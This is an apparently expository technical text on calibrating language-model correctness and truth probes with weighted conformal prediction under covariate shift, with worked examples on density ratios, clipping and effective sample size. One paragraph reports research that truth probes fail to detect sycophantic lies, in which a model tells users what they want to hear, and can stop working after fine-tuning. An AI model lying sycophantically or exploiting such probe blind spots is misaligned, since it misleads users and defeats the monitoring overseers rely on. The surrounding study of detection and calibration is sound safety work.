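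Split conformal prediction then produces a set of candidate answers instead of a decision to accept or abstain. A miss is a set that contains no right answer. For some questions, none of the sampled answers is right. Wang and colleagues keep these questions in the calibration set because removing them would change its distribution. But if they make up 12% of a large calibration set, no finite threshold can keep the miss rate to a 10% target.

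The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. When the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, the average miss rates were below their targets.

| Target | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| 30% | 23.7% | 24.2% |

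The gap of about 6 points at the 30% target is too large for the sample-size correction to explain. Tied scores are a possible cause, since the score includes a count of identical answers.

Wang and colleagues then calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another. The average miss rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an earlier method that uses only the model's outputs. The prediction sets were also smaller, averaging 1.8 answers instead of 2.2. The gains were largest on harder transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering.

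These figures show that the internal score did better than the older one, but not that it kept its guarantee. The study does not give the target miss rate alongside the cross-domain results. If it was 10%, both methods missed too often, and if it was 20% or 30%, both were within the limit on average. Averages over many pairs of subjects can also hide pairs with much higher miss rates. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their method restores validity under a shift.

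The most direct measurement for trained activation probes is the test described earlier, in which Azizian and colleagues held out one dataset at a time. Wrong endorsements stayed within the limit on average, but not on every task. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test on invented cities could not measure coverage, because neither available label was right.

### Where correctness probes keep their ranking

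Many more studies have tested whether a probe still separates right answers from wrong ones on new data. Most report AUROC, and a few report accuracy. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-only probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other kinds of question. The table gives the range of AUROC across their six models.

| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions not used in training | 0.73–0.83 |
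| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?" | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

For five of the six models, the probe was better at ranking city questions than the trivia questions it had learned from. It also worked on simple arithmetic, so the presence of numbers alone does not explain its failure on GSM8K. GSM8K problems take several steps of reasoning, and a probe that reads the activation before the model starts to reason may have little information about whether the answer will be correct. More trivia examples did not improve the result.

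A good result on familiar questions does not predict success on new ones. A classifier given only the question text, not the model's activations, did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models. On simple arithmetic, its AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.53. It had probably learned which trivia topics each model tended to get wrong, which did not help with arithmetic.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports weaker transfer for correctness probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Training the probes on several datasets improved results considerably for the instruction-tuned models. Mistral 7B, for example, gained 42 points on the science questions of SciQ and 33 on CommonsenseQA. The older GPT-2 models gained at most 5 points.

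These AUROC figures don't measure whether a threshold would keep its error rate. A shift that raises every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged but lets more wrong answers pass the threshold. Conversely, a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 on GSM8K would accept no wrong answers if all its scores fell below the threshold, though it would accept no right answers either.

### Where truth probes keep their ranking

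Probes that classify supplied statements have similarly mixed results. *Rift* (2026) trained a linear probe to tell a small Qwen model's lies from its honest answers in one subject (geography, science or history), and the probe then separated them perfectly in the other two. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the study did not test whether the probe worked in other formats. Also, an acceptance rule usually has to catch honest mistakes, which may look quite different inside a model from deliberate lies.

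Changing the form of a statement can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the original statements. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. A developer who chose a layer by its performance on ordinary statements could therefore pick one where the probe fails on negated statements.

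*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines a related case from Marks and Tegmark's 2023 work on truth probes. Probes trained on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers were 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and 55% accurate with the 70-billion-parameter version. A classifier trained only on the wording scored 0%. It had presumably learned which numbers tend to make "larger than" statements true, and the same pattern makes "smaller than" statements false. The smaller model's probe may have relied partly on similar cues.

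A probe's accuracy can also depend on the reason for a falsehood. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well between five types of truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred to these lies much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that training a base model to chat changes what a truth probe can detect. An existing probe may therefore stop working after a developer fine-tunes the model.

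Azizian and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for these failures. They found that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions in activation space, and that transfer succeeds only where the directions are similar. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the paper's domains together did well on every one of them, so poor transfer from a single dataset does not prove that no shared direction exists. Even with a shared direction, one threshold might not keep the same error rate in every domain.

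## Reweighting the calibration questions under covariate shift

When covariate shift is the only change, a developer can restore the coverage guarantee without labelling new answers by reweighting the calibration questions. Each question's weight is its density ratio, or how many times as probable it is in use as in calibration, so kinds of questions that have become more common get more weight and the rest get less. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that the guarantee holds when these ratios are known. Developers usually have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.

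### Weighted exchangeability

Suppose again that someone sees n calibration questions and one new question, all with graded answers, without knowing which is new. Let p(x) be the probability of question x in calibration, q(x) its probability in use, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) its weight. If question i is the new one, it came from q and all the others came from p. The probability of this arrangement is proportional to

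q(xᵢ) × (product of p(xⱼ) over the other n questions) = w(xᵢ) × (product of p(xⱼ) over all n + 1 questions)

The product on the right is the same whichever question is new, so

P(question i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / (sum of all n + 1 weights)

Under covariate shift, the probabilities of the answers and their labels given the question are the same in both settings, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities of the questions.

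Tibshirani and colleagues call such data weighted exchangeable. In their definition, the joint density of the examples is the product of one weight function per example and a function that does not depend on their order. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Independent draws from different distributions also satisfy the definition, with density ratios as the weights, and so do some dependent data.

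### The weighted quantile

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n + 1 examples an equal share, 1/(n + 1), of the total. The weighted version changes the shares:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration question and of the new question.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the normalised weights add up to 1.
3. Attach each calibration question's normalised weight to its nonconformity score, and attach the new question's normalised weight to a score of infinity.
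4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up the weights. The threshold is the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α.

The list must include the new example's nonconformity score, but that score is unknown because the label is unknown. Infinity is a safe substitute because, if the true score is above the threshold, replacing it with infinity doesn't change the threshold. The new score therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, as it would if its true value were in the list. The "+ 1" in the unweighted formula has the same purpose.

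For the wrong-answer version, the system needs the lowest threshold that satisfies

(weight of wrong calibration answers above the threshold + weight of the new question) / (total calibration weight + weight of the new question) ≤ α

Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so a developer needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant. The new question's weight appears in the formula, so the threshold can vary between questions and is stricter for those with larger weights. A developer who wants a single threshold can replace the new question's weight with the largest weight any question could have, which keeps the guarantee but makes the system somewhat more cautious.

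The weighted guarantee gives an upper limit on the error rate but no lower limit. Without weights, and with no tied scores, coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1). With weights, a single score can carry a large share of the total weight, and coverage may exceed its target by more if the threshold has to move past that score. Tibshirani and colleagues conclude that a useful upper limit on coverage does not seem possible without further conditions on the weights.

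Barber and colleagues also studied weighted calibration, but with weights that the developer fixes in advance, for example to favour recent data. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) compares these with density-ratio weights. Fixed weights can help with unknown shifts of any kind, but the coverage they guarantee generally falls short of the target. Density-ratio weights guarantee the target coverage if the change is a covariate shift.

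### A test on wing-noise data

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA wing sections. A linear model predicted the noise level from five features, such as frequency and angle, and conformal calibration put an interval around each prediction, with a target coverage of 90%. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted the model on a random quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They then drew a second test set that favoured low frequencies and high values of one other feature, using a formula that gave them the exact weights.

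| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as calibration | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Exact | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated | 91.0% |

The weights brought average coverage back to its target, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift. Estimating the weights is easier here than it would be for activations, because these data have only five features and an activation has thousands.

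The weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted ones based on an equivalent amount of calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which they had fitted to the old mix and did not adjust. A correctness probe would have the same limitation, because reweighting changes the threshold but does not improve the probe's ranking of answers. If the probe ranks maths answers poorly, the system may have to reject many correct ones.

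### Weights for wrong answers alone

Under covariate shift, the ordinary density ratio for questions is enough to reweight the wrong-answer version. This avoids directly computing a separate ratio that compares wrong answers in use with wrong answers in calibration, which would require labelled answers from the new source.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of question x among wrong calibration answers is

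p(x | wrong) = P(wrong | x) × p(x) / P(wrong in calibration)

The formula for wrong answers in use is the same with q in place of p. Dividing the second by the first cancels P(wrong | x), which has not changed, and leaves

q(x | wrong) / p(x | wrong) = w(x) × P(wrong in calibration) / P(wrong in use)

The last fraction is the same for every question, so it cancels when the weights are normalised.

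In the two-domain example, trivia falls from 90% of calibration questions to 50% of questions in use, so its weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Maths rises from 10% to 50%, so its weight is 5. The model is wrong on 24% of calibration questions and 40% of questions in use, and multiplying both weights by 0.24/0.40 gives one third for trivia and 3 for maths. Counting only wrong answers gives the same two weights, because trivia falls from 75% of them to 25% and maths rises from 25% to 75%. With either pair of weights, a wrong maths answer counts nine times as much as a wrong trivia answer.

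A single weight per domain is correct only if the mix of questions within each domain has not changed. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the general case, in which a simple variable such as the domain determines which questions people ask, and only that variable's distribution has shifted. The variable's density ratio is then also the density ratio for the full data, so the developer needs only the new share of maths questions, not a model of every question's text. If users have also moved from arithmetic to calculus, the weight of 3 is too low for some maths questions and too high for others.

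### The two-domain example with weights

Suppose the calibration set has 750 wrong trivia answers and 250 wrong maths answers.

| | Trivia | Maths | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calibration answers | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each | 1/3 | 3 | |
| Total weight | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Weight above a threshold of 0.70 | 12.5 (5%) | 187.5 (25%) | 200 (20%) |
| Weight above a threshold of 0.80 | 2.5 (1%) | 97.5 (13%) | 100 (10%) |

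At a threshold of 0.70, the false-accept rate is 10% unweighted and 20% weighted. The weighted rate matches the rate in use, and the developer has found it without grading any new answers. At 0.80, the weighted rate is 10% but the unweighted rate is only 4%, so a developer who ignored the shift would probably reject this threshold as too strict.

The new question's own weight moves the conformal threshold slightly above 0.80. The weights of the calibration answers above the threshold can total at most 97.3 for a new maths question and 99.7 for a new trivia question.

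The usual calculation starts from a target error rate and finds a threshold. Prinster and colleagues use the term "error assessment" for the reverse task, finding the error rate at a threshold already in use. For numerical predictions, they give a method with a guarantee under covariate shift. The user specifies how large a deviation counts as an error, and the method estimates how likely one is.

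### What the weighted calibration set is worth

Unequal weights make the threshold depend heavily on a few answers. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the squared weights add up to 750 × 1/9 + 250 × 9, or about 2,333. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,333, or about 429, less than half the original 1,000 answers. With a 10% target, the standard deviation of a single threshold's false-accept rate rises from about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 unweighted answers to about 1.4 points with 429.

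The formula is a rule of thumb, but it worked well on the wing data. Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on the unshifted test data, using only as many calibration points as the formula gave, and coverage varied almost exactly as much as it had with weights.

The overall effective sample size of 429 can be too optimistic when the answers with large weights score near or above the threshold. In the two-domain example, only about 40 wrong answers score above 0.80, and the maths answers among them carry 97.5 of the 100 units of weight. These 40 answers have an effective sample size of 34, whereas a tenth of 429 would be 43. Calculated directly, the standard deviation of the false-accept rate is about 1.6 points, not the 1.4 implied by an effective sample size of 429.

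Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, reach a similar conclusion about selective error. In one family of simulations, they compared two predictors of how many labelled examples a certificate would need. A measure based only on the weights of accepted examples had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number needed, while the effective sample size of the whole set had a rank correlation of 0.03. They limit this finding to that family and have not proved that the effective sample size of the whole set is the wrong measure in general, but a developer can easily compute both.

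### When the threshold is infinite

Suppose tax-law questions account for 1 in 10,000 wrong answers in calibration and 1 in 50 in use, so a new tax-law question has a weight of 200. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, the new question's normalised weight is 200/1,200, or 16.7%.

With a 10% target, the running total of weights has to reach 90%, but the calibration scores account for only 83.3%. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the system abstains however high the answer's probe score is. This happens whenever the new question's normalised weight exceeds the target α. With a calibration total of 1,000, the largest weight before normalisation that still allows a finite threshold is about 111 for a 10% target and about 10 for a 1% target.

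The unweighted method has the same limit, since a 10% target requires at least nine calibration answers. Here, the calibration set's total weight is only five times the new question's weight of 200. If the set had happened to contain four more wrong tax answers, the total would have been 1,800 and the new question's normalised weight exactly 10%. The system could then have accepted the new answer, but only if it scored above every wrong answer in the calibration set.

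The theorem requires overlap, which means that every kind of question that can occur in use can also occur in calibration. Without overlap, the density ratio is infinite for the questions that cannot occur in calibration. If a developer gives those questions a moderate weight instead, for example by capping all weights at 20, the thresholds will be finite, but the theorem no longer applies.

Abstaining on these questions preserves the guarantee, but people who ask the newest kinds of questions may get no answers. If such questions are rare, the overall acceptance rate can stay high even when none of them are answered.

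### Weighting the joint error

Conformal risk control extends in the same way. To bound the joint error, the developer weights all the calibration answers, right and wrong, and picks the lowest threshold for which

(weight of wrong answers above the threshold + weight of the new question) / (total weight of all answers + weight of the new question) ≤ α

In the two-domain example, the 1,000 wrong answers come from about 4,170 questions, of which 3,750 are on trivia and 417 on maths. With weights of 0.56 for trivia and 5 for maths, the estimated joint error is 8% at a threshold of 0.70 and 4% at 0.80. The estimate at 0.70 matches the joint error for the new mix, while the unweighted estimate would be 2.4%.

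Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, obtain the same bound by another route. They give each new case a p-value. For a probe, it can be the left-hand side of the formula above, with the new answer's own score as the threshold. If few wrong calibration answers score higher than the new answer, and its own weight is small, the p-value is small. Jin and Candès prove that

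P(p-value ≤ α and the answer is wrong) ≤ α

The rule "accept if the p-value is at most α" therefore has a joint error of at most α. They point out that this differs from the classical guarantee for p-values because the answer's correctness is random.

### Thinning the calibration set

The binomial limits on selective error do not apply directly to weighted answers, because one error with a weight of 5 is not the same as five independent errors. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping each calibration answer with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest possible weight, and discarding the rest. If the calibration answers are independent draws from the old distribution, the remaining answers are independent draws from the new one, so every unweighted method applies to them.

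In the example, the developer keeps all 417 maths answers and a random ninth of the 3,750 trivia answers, which leaves about 830 answers split evenly between the domains. At a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts about 417 of them, and about 67 of those are wrong. The observed selective error is 16%, compared with 4.3% in the full calibration set. If the developer fixed the threshold in advance, the 95% upper limit is about 19%.

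Thinning wastes data. It keeps about 333 of the 1,000 wrong answers, whereas the weighted set had an effective size of 429. If the largest weight were 200 times the average, thinning would keep only 1 answer in 200.

The surviving wrong answers can also support a limit on the false-accept rate that holds for most calibration sets instead of on average. For a 10% limit with 95% confidence, the threshold could let through only about 7% of the 333. *FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) offers this kind of guarantee for language models. It treats hallucination detection as a hypothesis test and bounds the probability of classifying a hallucination as truthful, which is the false-accept rate, at a level the user chooses. The guarantee holds with high probability for any number of labelled examples and any model. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the test strongly controls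 the rate of classifying truthful answers as hallucinations, and it extends the method to covariate shift. Abstaining in this way improved accuracy by over 40% on question-answering benchmarks, but that result does not test the guarantee under a shift.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) also uses a selected subset of the labelled examples, together with unlabelled queries from the new source, to bound a prompt's losses under covariate shift.

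Resampling resembles thinning but can draw the same answer several times. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses it in a factuality filter for language models. The paper puts more of the easy medical questions in the calibration pool and more of the hard ones in the test pool, then resamples the calibration questions according to estimated density ratios. It reports that this can reduce the effect of the shift. In the two-domain example, though, a resampled set of 1,000 wrong answers would contain each maths answer about three times. An ordinary conformal formula would count the copies as separate evidence, as it does with paraphrases of one claim.

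### Selecting answers from a batch

Jin and Candès bound the false discovery rate for a batch of answers. This is the expected share of wrong answers among those the system accepts, counting the share as zero if it accepts none. The false discovery rate equals the joint error for a batch of one, and is close to the selective error when the system accepts many answers from a large batch.

The classical method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values in the batch and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m, where q is the target. It then accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. With 100 answers and a 10% target, the system can accept 40 answers if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 4%. The joint-error bound explains this cut-off. At a fixed cut-off of 4%, we expect at most 4 of the 100 answers to be both accepted and wrong, and 4 is 10%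 of the 40 accepted.

However, the cut-off is not fixed, and all the p-values share one calibration set. Without weights, this dependence is harmless because a calibration set that makes one p-value small tends to make the others small too. Weighting can break this pattern, since the same low calibration weights can make one p-value small and others larger. Jin and Candès construct a case in which the p-values lack the positive dependence that the usual proof requires.

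Their solution, Weighted Conformalized Selection, gives each answer its own cut-off. For a given answer, the method recomputes the other answers' p-values as though that answer belonged to the calibration set, then runs the classical procedure with the answer's own p-value set to zero. If the procedure accepts r answers, the given answer passes when its original p-value is at most qr/m. A final step prunes some of the answers that passed. With known weights and independent data, the false discovery rate is at most q for calibration sets of any size.

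Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 molecules from a search for HIV drugs. They favoured molecules with high predicted activity when choosing the calibration set, so they knew the weights. In 200 runs with targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, the error stayed within the target, apart from random variation. The classical procedure also met the targets, and Jin and Candès consider it a reasonable option in practice. Both methods require a batch, so they suit screening stored answers better than a chat service that must decide on each answer as it arrives.

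### Requiring a minimum acceptance rate

A system can meet a limit on selective error by answering almost nothing. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues therefore also require the system to answer at least a given share of questions under the new mix. Their method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or reports that it cannot certify one.

The method uses labelled answers from the old source to assess errors and unlabelled questions from the new source to assess the acceptance rate. The number of labelled answers needed rises steeply as the required acceptance rate approaches the highest rate the probe or other score can achieve. In the main simulations, halving the gap between these two rates roughly quadrupled that number.

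Liu and colleagues also checked 1,024 simulated settings. Their method certified a threshold in 583 of them with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which does not guarantee that both requirements are met, clearly violated them in 40 settings. When they moved from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles to NewsQA's questions about news, their method certified no threshold. The highest acceptance rate it could support appeared to be below the required minimum.

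### An average over the new mix

Reweighting restores a guarantee that holds on average across the questions in use. At a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, but 1% of wrong trivia answers and 13% of wrong maths answers. Someone who asks only maths questions therefore faces a rate above the target. If maths later makes up 90% of wrong answers, the overall rate will rise to 11.8% unless the developer updates the weights. *CoFact*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this kind of continuing change in a conformal method for the factuality of language-model outputs.

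With 250 wrong maths answers, a developer could do better by calibrating each domain separately than by weighting. Weighting is more useful when some groups are too small to calibrate alone, or when questions differ by degree, such as in length or difficulty.

Some methods fall between calibrating for one overall average and setting a separate threshold for every group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) gives guarantees that hold simultaneously for every covariate shift described by a non-negative weight function in a set the developer chooses. If the set contains every combination of a trivia weight and a maths weight, the guarantee covers each domain and every mix of the two. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li instead learn a threshold that varies with the prompt's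 features, because a single threshold can give hard prompts too little coverage and easy prompts too much.

Reweighting does not guarantee coverage for each individual question. Tibshirani and colleagues call exact coverage at almost every point, for every possible distribution, "far too strong" a requirement. They suggest instead using weights to aim for average coverage in the neighbourhood of a chosen point. For a probe, that would mean giving the most weight to the calibration questions most similar to the new one. A narrower neighbourhood would reduce the effective sample size.

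## Estimating the weights for questions and activations

In the two-domain example, the developer knew what share of users' questions were about trivia and maths, so they could calculate the weights by division. Many developers have only a sample of graded calibration questions and a sample of ungraded questions from users. They can estimate density ratios by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. This can work well when a few simple variables describe the questions, but it often fails when the classifier takes full prompts or activations as input.

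### From a classifier to a density ratio

The developer can estimate c(x), the probability that question x came from a user rather than the calibration set, without grading the users' questions. To do this, the developer pools the two samples, labels each question with its source, and trains a classifier to predict the source.

If the pool contains n calibration questions and m user questions, the odds that x came from a user are m × q(x) to n × p(x), where q and p are again its probabilities in use and in calibration. Rearranging gives the weight:

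w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × n/m

The factor n/m corrects for the unequal sample sizes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a method described below.

Suppose the calibration set has 3,750 trivia and 417 maths questions, and the developer collects 1,000 questions from users, half on each subject. A perfect classifier whose only input is the subject gives a maths question a probability of 500/917, or 54.5%, of coming from a user. The odds are 1.2, and multiplying them by 4,167/1,000, the ratio of calibration questions to user questions, gives a weight of 5. A trivia question has a probability of 11.8% and a weight of 0.56. Both weights match those in the previous section.

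The factor n/m is the same for every question, so it cancels in the weighted quantile. But it matters if the developer caps the weights at a fixed value. Some software rebalances the two groups during training. The odds then already assume equal samples, so the developer should leave the factor out.

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just correctly ranked. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, while 0.999 means odds of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change a weight tenfold. A classifier that has memorised the calibration questions will also give them weights that are too low. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, avoid this by fitting the weights on a training split separate from the calibration split.

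Before relying on the weights, a developer can check whether they balance the two samples. After weighting, the calibration questions should match the users' questions in, for example, average length and the share that contain numbers. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a way to check proposed weights before they enter the weighted quantile. This kind of check covers only the features the developer chooses, and it can't detect a change in how often the model is right.

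### What wrong weights cost

Lei and Candès work on estimating how a treatment would affect an individual. People who received the treatment may differ from those who did not, which creates a covariate shift between the observed outcomes and the ones to predict. For weights ŵ estimated on separate data and scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, Lei and Candès prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

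where the average is over calibration questions. When overlap holds, the subtracted term is the total-variation distance between the real mix of questions in use and the mix that the estimated weights describe. Weighted calibration keeps its guarantee for the described mix, so the error rate for the real mix can exceed the target by at most this distance.

Suppose the developer in the two-domain example believes that maths makes up 30% of users' questions, when the true share is 50%. The estimated weights are 0.78 for trivia and 3 for maths, and the bound allows a loss of 20 percentage points. The actual loss can be much smaller, as at a threshold of 0.70, where the estimated weights give a joint error of 5.2% and the true rate is 8%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible probe, including one that makes all its mistakes on the questions with the wrong weights. The developer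 can't compute the bound without the true weights, but can use it to see roughly how much loss a given mistake in the weights could cause.

Lei and Candès also bound how far weighted coverage can exceed its target, a question Tibshirani and colleagues left open. If the true weights are known and have an upper limit, and no scores tie, the excess is at most a constant divided by n, as it is without weights. When the weights can occasionally be very large, the excess may shrink more slowly as n grows.

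They also prove that, for numerical predictions, coverage is approximately right if either the weights or the predicted quantiles are accurate. For a probe, the equivalent of accurate quantiles would be a score with the same distribution for every kind of wrong answer. The false-accept rate would then not depend on the mix of questions, so even bad weights would do little harm. The probe in the two-domain example is far from this, since it accepts wrong maths answers five times as often as wrong trivia answers.

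### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit B with B. This stops a few questions from dominating the threshold, but the clipped weights describe a different mix of questions from the real one. It follows from Lei and Candès' bound that clipping otherwise correct weights costs at most

E[max(w(X) − B, 0)]

which is the share of the real mix that the limit cuts off.

In the earlier example, tax-law questions made up 1 in 10,000 wrong answers in calibration and 1 in 50 in use, so their weight is 200. Limiting weights to 20 reduces a new tax-law question's share of the total weight from 16.7% to about 2%, so the threshold can be finite. The limit can raise the overall false-accept rate by at most 180/10,000, or 1.8 percentage points, but all of that increase can fall on people who ask about tax law. Even accepting every wrong tax-law answer would add only about 2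 points to the overall rate.

Clipping distorts the error estimate more when the shift affects a large share of the questions. In the two-domain example, clipping the weights at 2 doubles the effective sample size of the 4,167 calibration questions from about 1,500 to about 3,000 and makes the threshold more stable. This increase is not evidence that the weights have improved, because the clipped weights correspond to a mix with only 29% maths. At a threshold of 0.70, they give an estimated joint error of 5.0%, so a developer with a 5% target would approve a threshold whose true joint error is 8%.

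### The conflict between overlap and stable correctness

The weights depend on what the developer treats as the input. One choice is the full prompt, including system instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. If the model is fixed and always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), the prompt determines the answer, and a fixed grader with fixed reference answers determines whether it is correct. The chance of a correct answer given the prompt is then either 0 or 1 and is the same in calibration and in use, so the covariate shift assumption holds.

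A calibration set drawn from a benchmark gives zero probability to most of the prompts that users write, so the overlap assumption fails. Even if every prompt were possible both in the benchmark and in real use, few would occur twice, so the developer could not estimate how much more common each one had become.

Hu and Su ran into a related problem in their study of peer influence, where weighting by question did not change coverage. Adding the other participants' messages to the input turns peer influence into a covariate shift, but an attacker can choose those messages freely. The messages then have no fixed distribution in deployment, so the density ratio does not exist.

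A developer can instead weight by a summary z of the prompt, such as its subject. The joint error in use is

sum over z of q(z) × P(accept and wrong | z)

If the second factor is the same in calibration and in use, the developer needs only the ratio q(z)/p(z). *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) relies on a condition of the same form for data with corrupted entries. Its method calibrates on the clean examples and weights them using a variable that explains which examples became corrupted.

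Summarizing the data cannot move two distributions further apart, so overlap and estimation tend to get easier as the summary gets coarser. But a coarser summary requires a stronger assumption about everything it leaves out.

| Basis for the weights | Overlap | What must be the same in both settings, given this input |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Almost none in practice | Nothing more, if the model, decoding and grader are fixed |
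| Activations that the probe reads | Poor, because thousands of numbers can separate the samples | The chance that the answer is correct |
| Sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) | Better, but still hundreds of numbers | The chance of a correct answer and the distribution of probe scores for right and wrong answers |
| Domain label | Good if calibration includes every domain | The same as for an embedding, within each domain |
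| Probe score | Usually good, and easy to check | The chance that the answer is correct at each score |

One advantage of activations over question embeddings is that they determine the probe score, so only the chance of a correct answer given the activations has to stay the same. A new system prompt can change the probe score without changing the question's embedding, and weights estimated from the embedding won't correct for that change.

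The probe score is the most convenient choice because estimating the ratio for a single number takes little data. Using it requires that answers with a given score be correct as often on the new questions as on the calibration questions. As described earlier, there is little evidence that this holds when probes trained on trivia are applied to multi-step mathematics.

Weighting can move the error estimate in the wrong direction, as the two-domain example shows. At a threshold of 0.70, 1.8% of accepted trivia answers are wrong, compared with 35% of accepted maths answers. Suppose the developer groups questions by whether they score above or below 0.70, then weights each group to match its share of users' questions. Users' answers clear the threshold 50.0% of the time, down from 55.6% in calibration, so answers above it get a weight of 0.90. This lowers the estimated joint error from 2.4% to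 2.2%, although the true rate has risen to 8%.

### Why activations make the weights degenerate

Slight shifts in many numbers can together separate two samples almost perfectly. Suppose the coordinates of an activation are independent and normally distributed, and each has an average 0.1 standard deviations higher for users' questions than for calibration questions. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier performs as follows.

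| Coordinates | Classifier accuracy | Effective sample size as a share of the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 90% |
| 384 | 84% | 2% |
| 3,584 | 99.9% | Less than one part in a trillion |

The share in the last column is exp(−0.01 × d) for d coordinates and a large calibration set. With 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen 2.5 7B, a typical user question has a weight of about 60 million and a typical calibration question has one close to zero. The new question therefore has nearly all the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the system abstains. A better classifier would not help, because these weights are already exact.

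Real activations have strongly correlated coordinates, so the problem may be less extreme than in the table. But a change of task can shift those coordinates by much more than 0.1 standard deviations. Azizian and colleagues found that activations cluster first by task, which suggests that a classifier would separate trivia from maths very easily.

Estimating the weights adds a second problem, because in a space with 3,584 dimensions a plane can almost always perfectly separate 1,000 calibration activations from 1,000 user activations, even when both samples come from the same distribution. An unrestricted linear classifier would then indicate a large shift where none exists. A developer can detect this by testing the classifier on questions not used to train it, where its accuracy should be near 50% if there is no shift.

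Removing coordinates reduces both problems but brings back the conflict described above. A developer who kept only ten directions in the activations, for example, would have to assume that the discarded ones carry no additional information about correctness that differs between the two settings.

### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

Lin and colleagues developed their method for this degenerate case. They convert each question into a 384-dimensional embedding and train a classifier to separate calibration questions from a batch of unlabelled questions in the new domain. They weight each calibration question by its estimated density ratio and replace the new question's weight with λ, which they set to the largest weight in the calibration set, so the whole batch shares one threshold.

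This effectively clips a single weight. As discussed in the previous section, a developer can safely use the largest weight that any question could have. The largest weight in the calibration set may be much smaller, because the questions with the highest weights may be missing from it. The guarantee for known ratios therefore does not cover this method, even if the classifier is perfect.

Lin and colleagues prove that λ's share of the total weight is between 1/(N + 1) and 1/(√N + 1), where N is the effective sample size. For a 10% target, the threshold is therefore always finite when N is at least 81 and always infinite when N is below 9.

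Their main theorem does cover the version they tested. It guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of total-variation distances, similar to those in Barber and colleagues' limit. It holds for any weights that do not use labels from the new domain, so it does not require accurate density ratios. But the distances are unknown, so a developer cannot tell how far below 90% the coverage might fall.

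Lin and colleagues also show that the loss is small if the heavily weighted calibration questions are close to the new question in the embedding and the scores change smoothly from one question to the next. The first condition is hard to meet with one set of weights for a whole batch, because two random questions from the same domain can be far apart. The bound can therefore allow a large loss even when the weights match the two domains perfectly.

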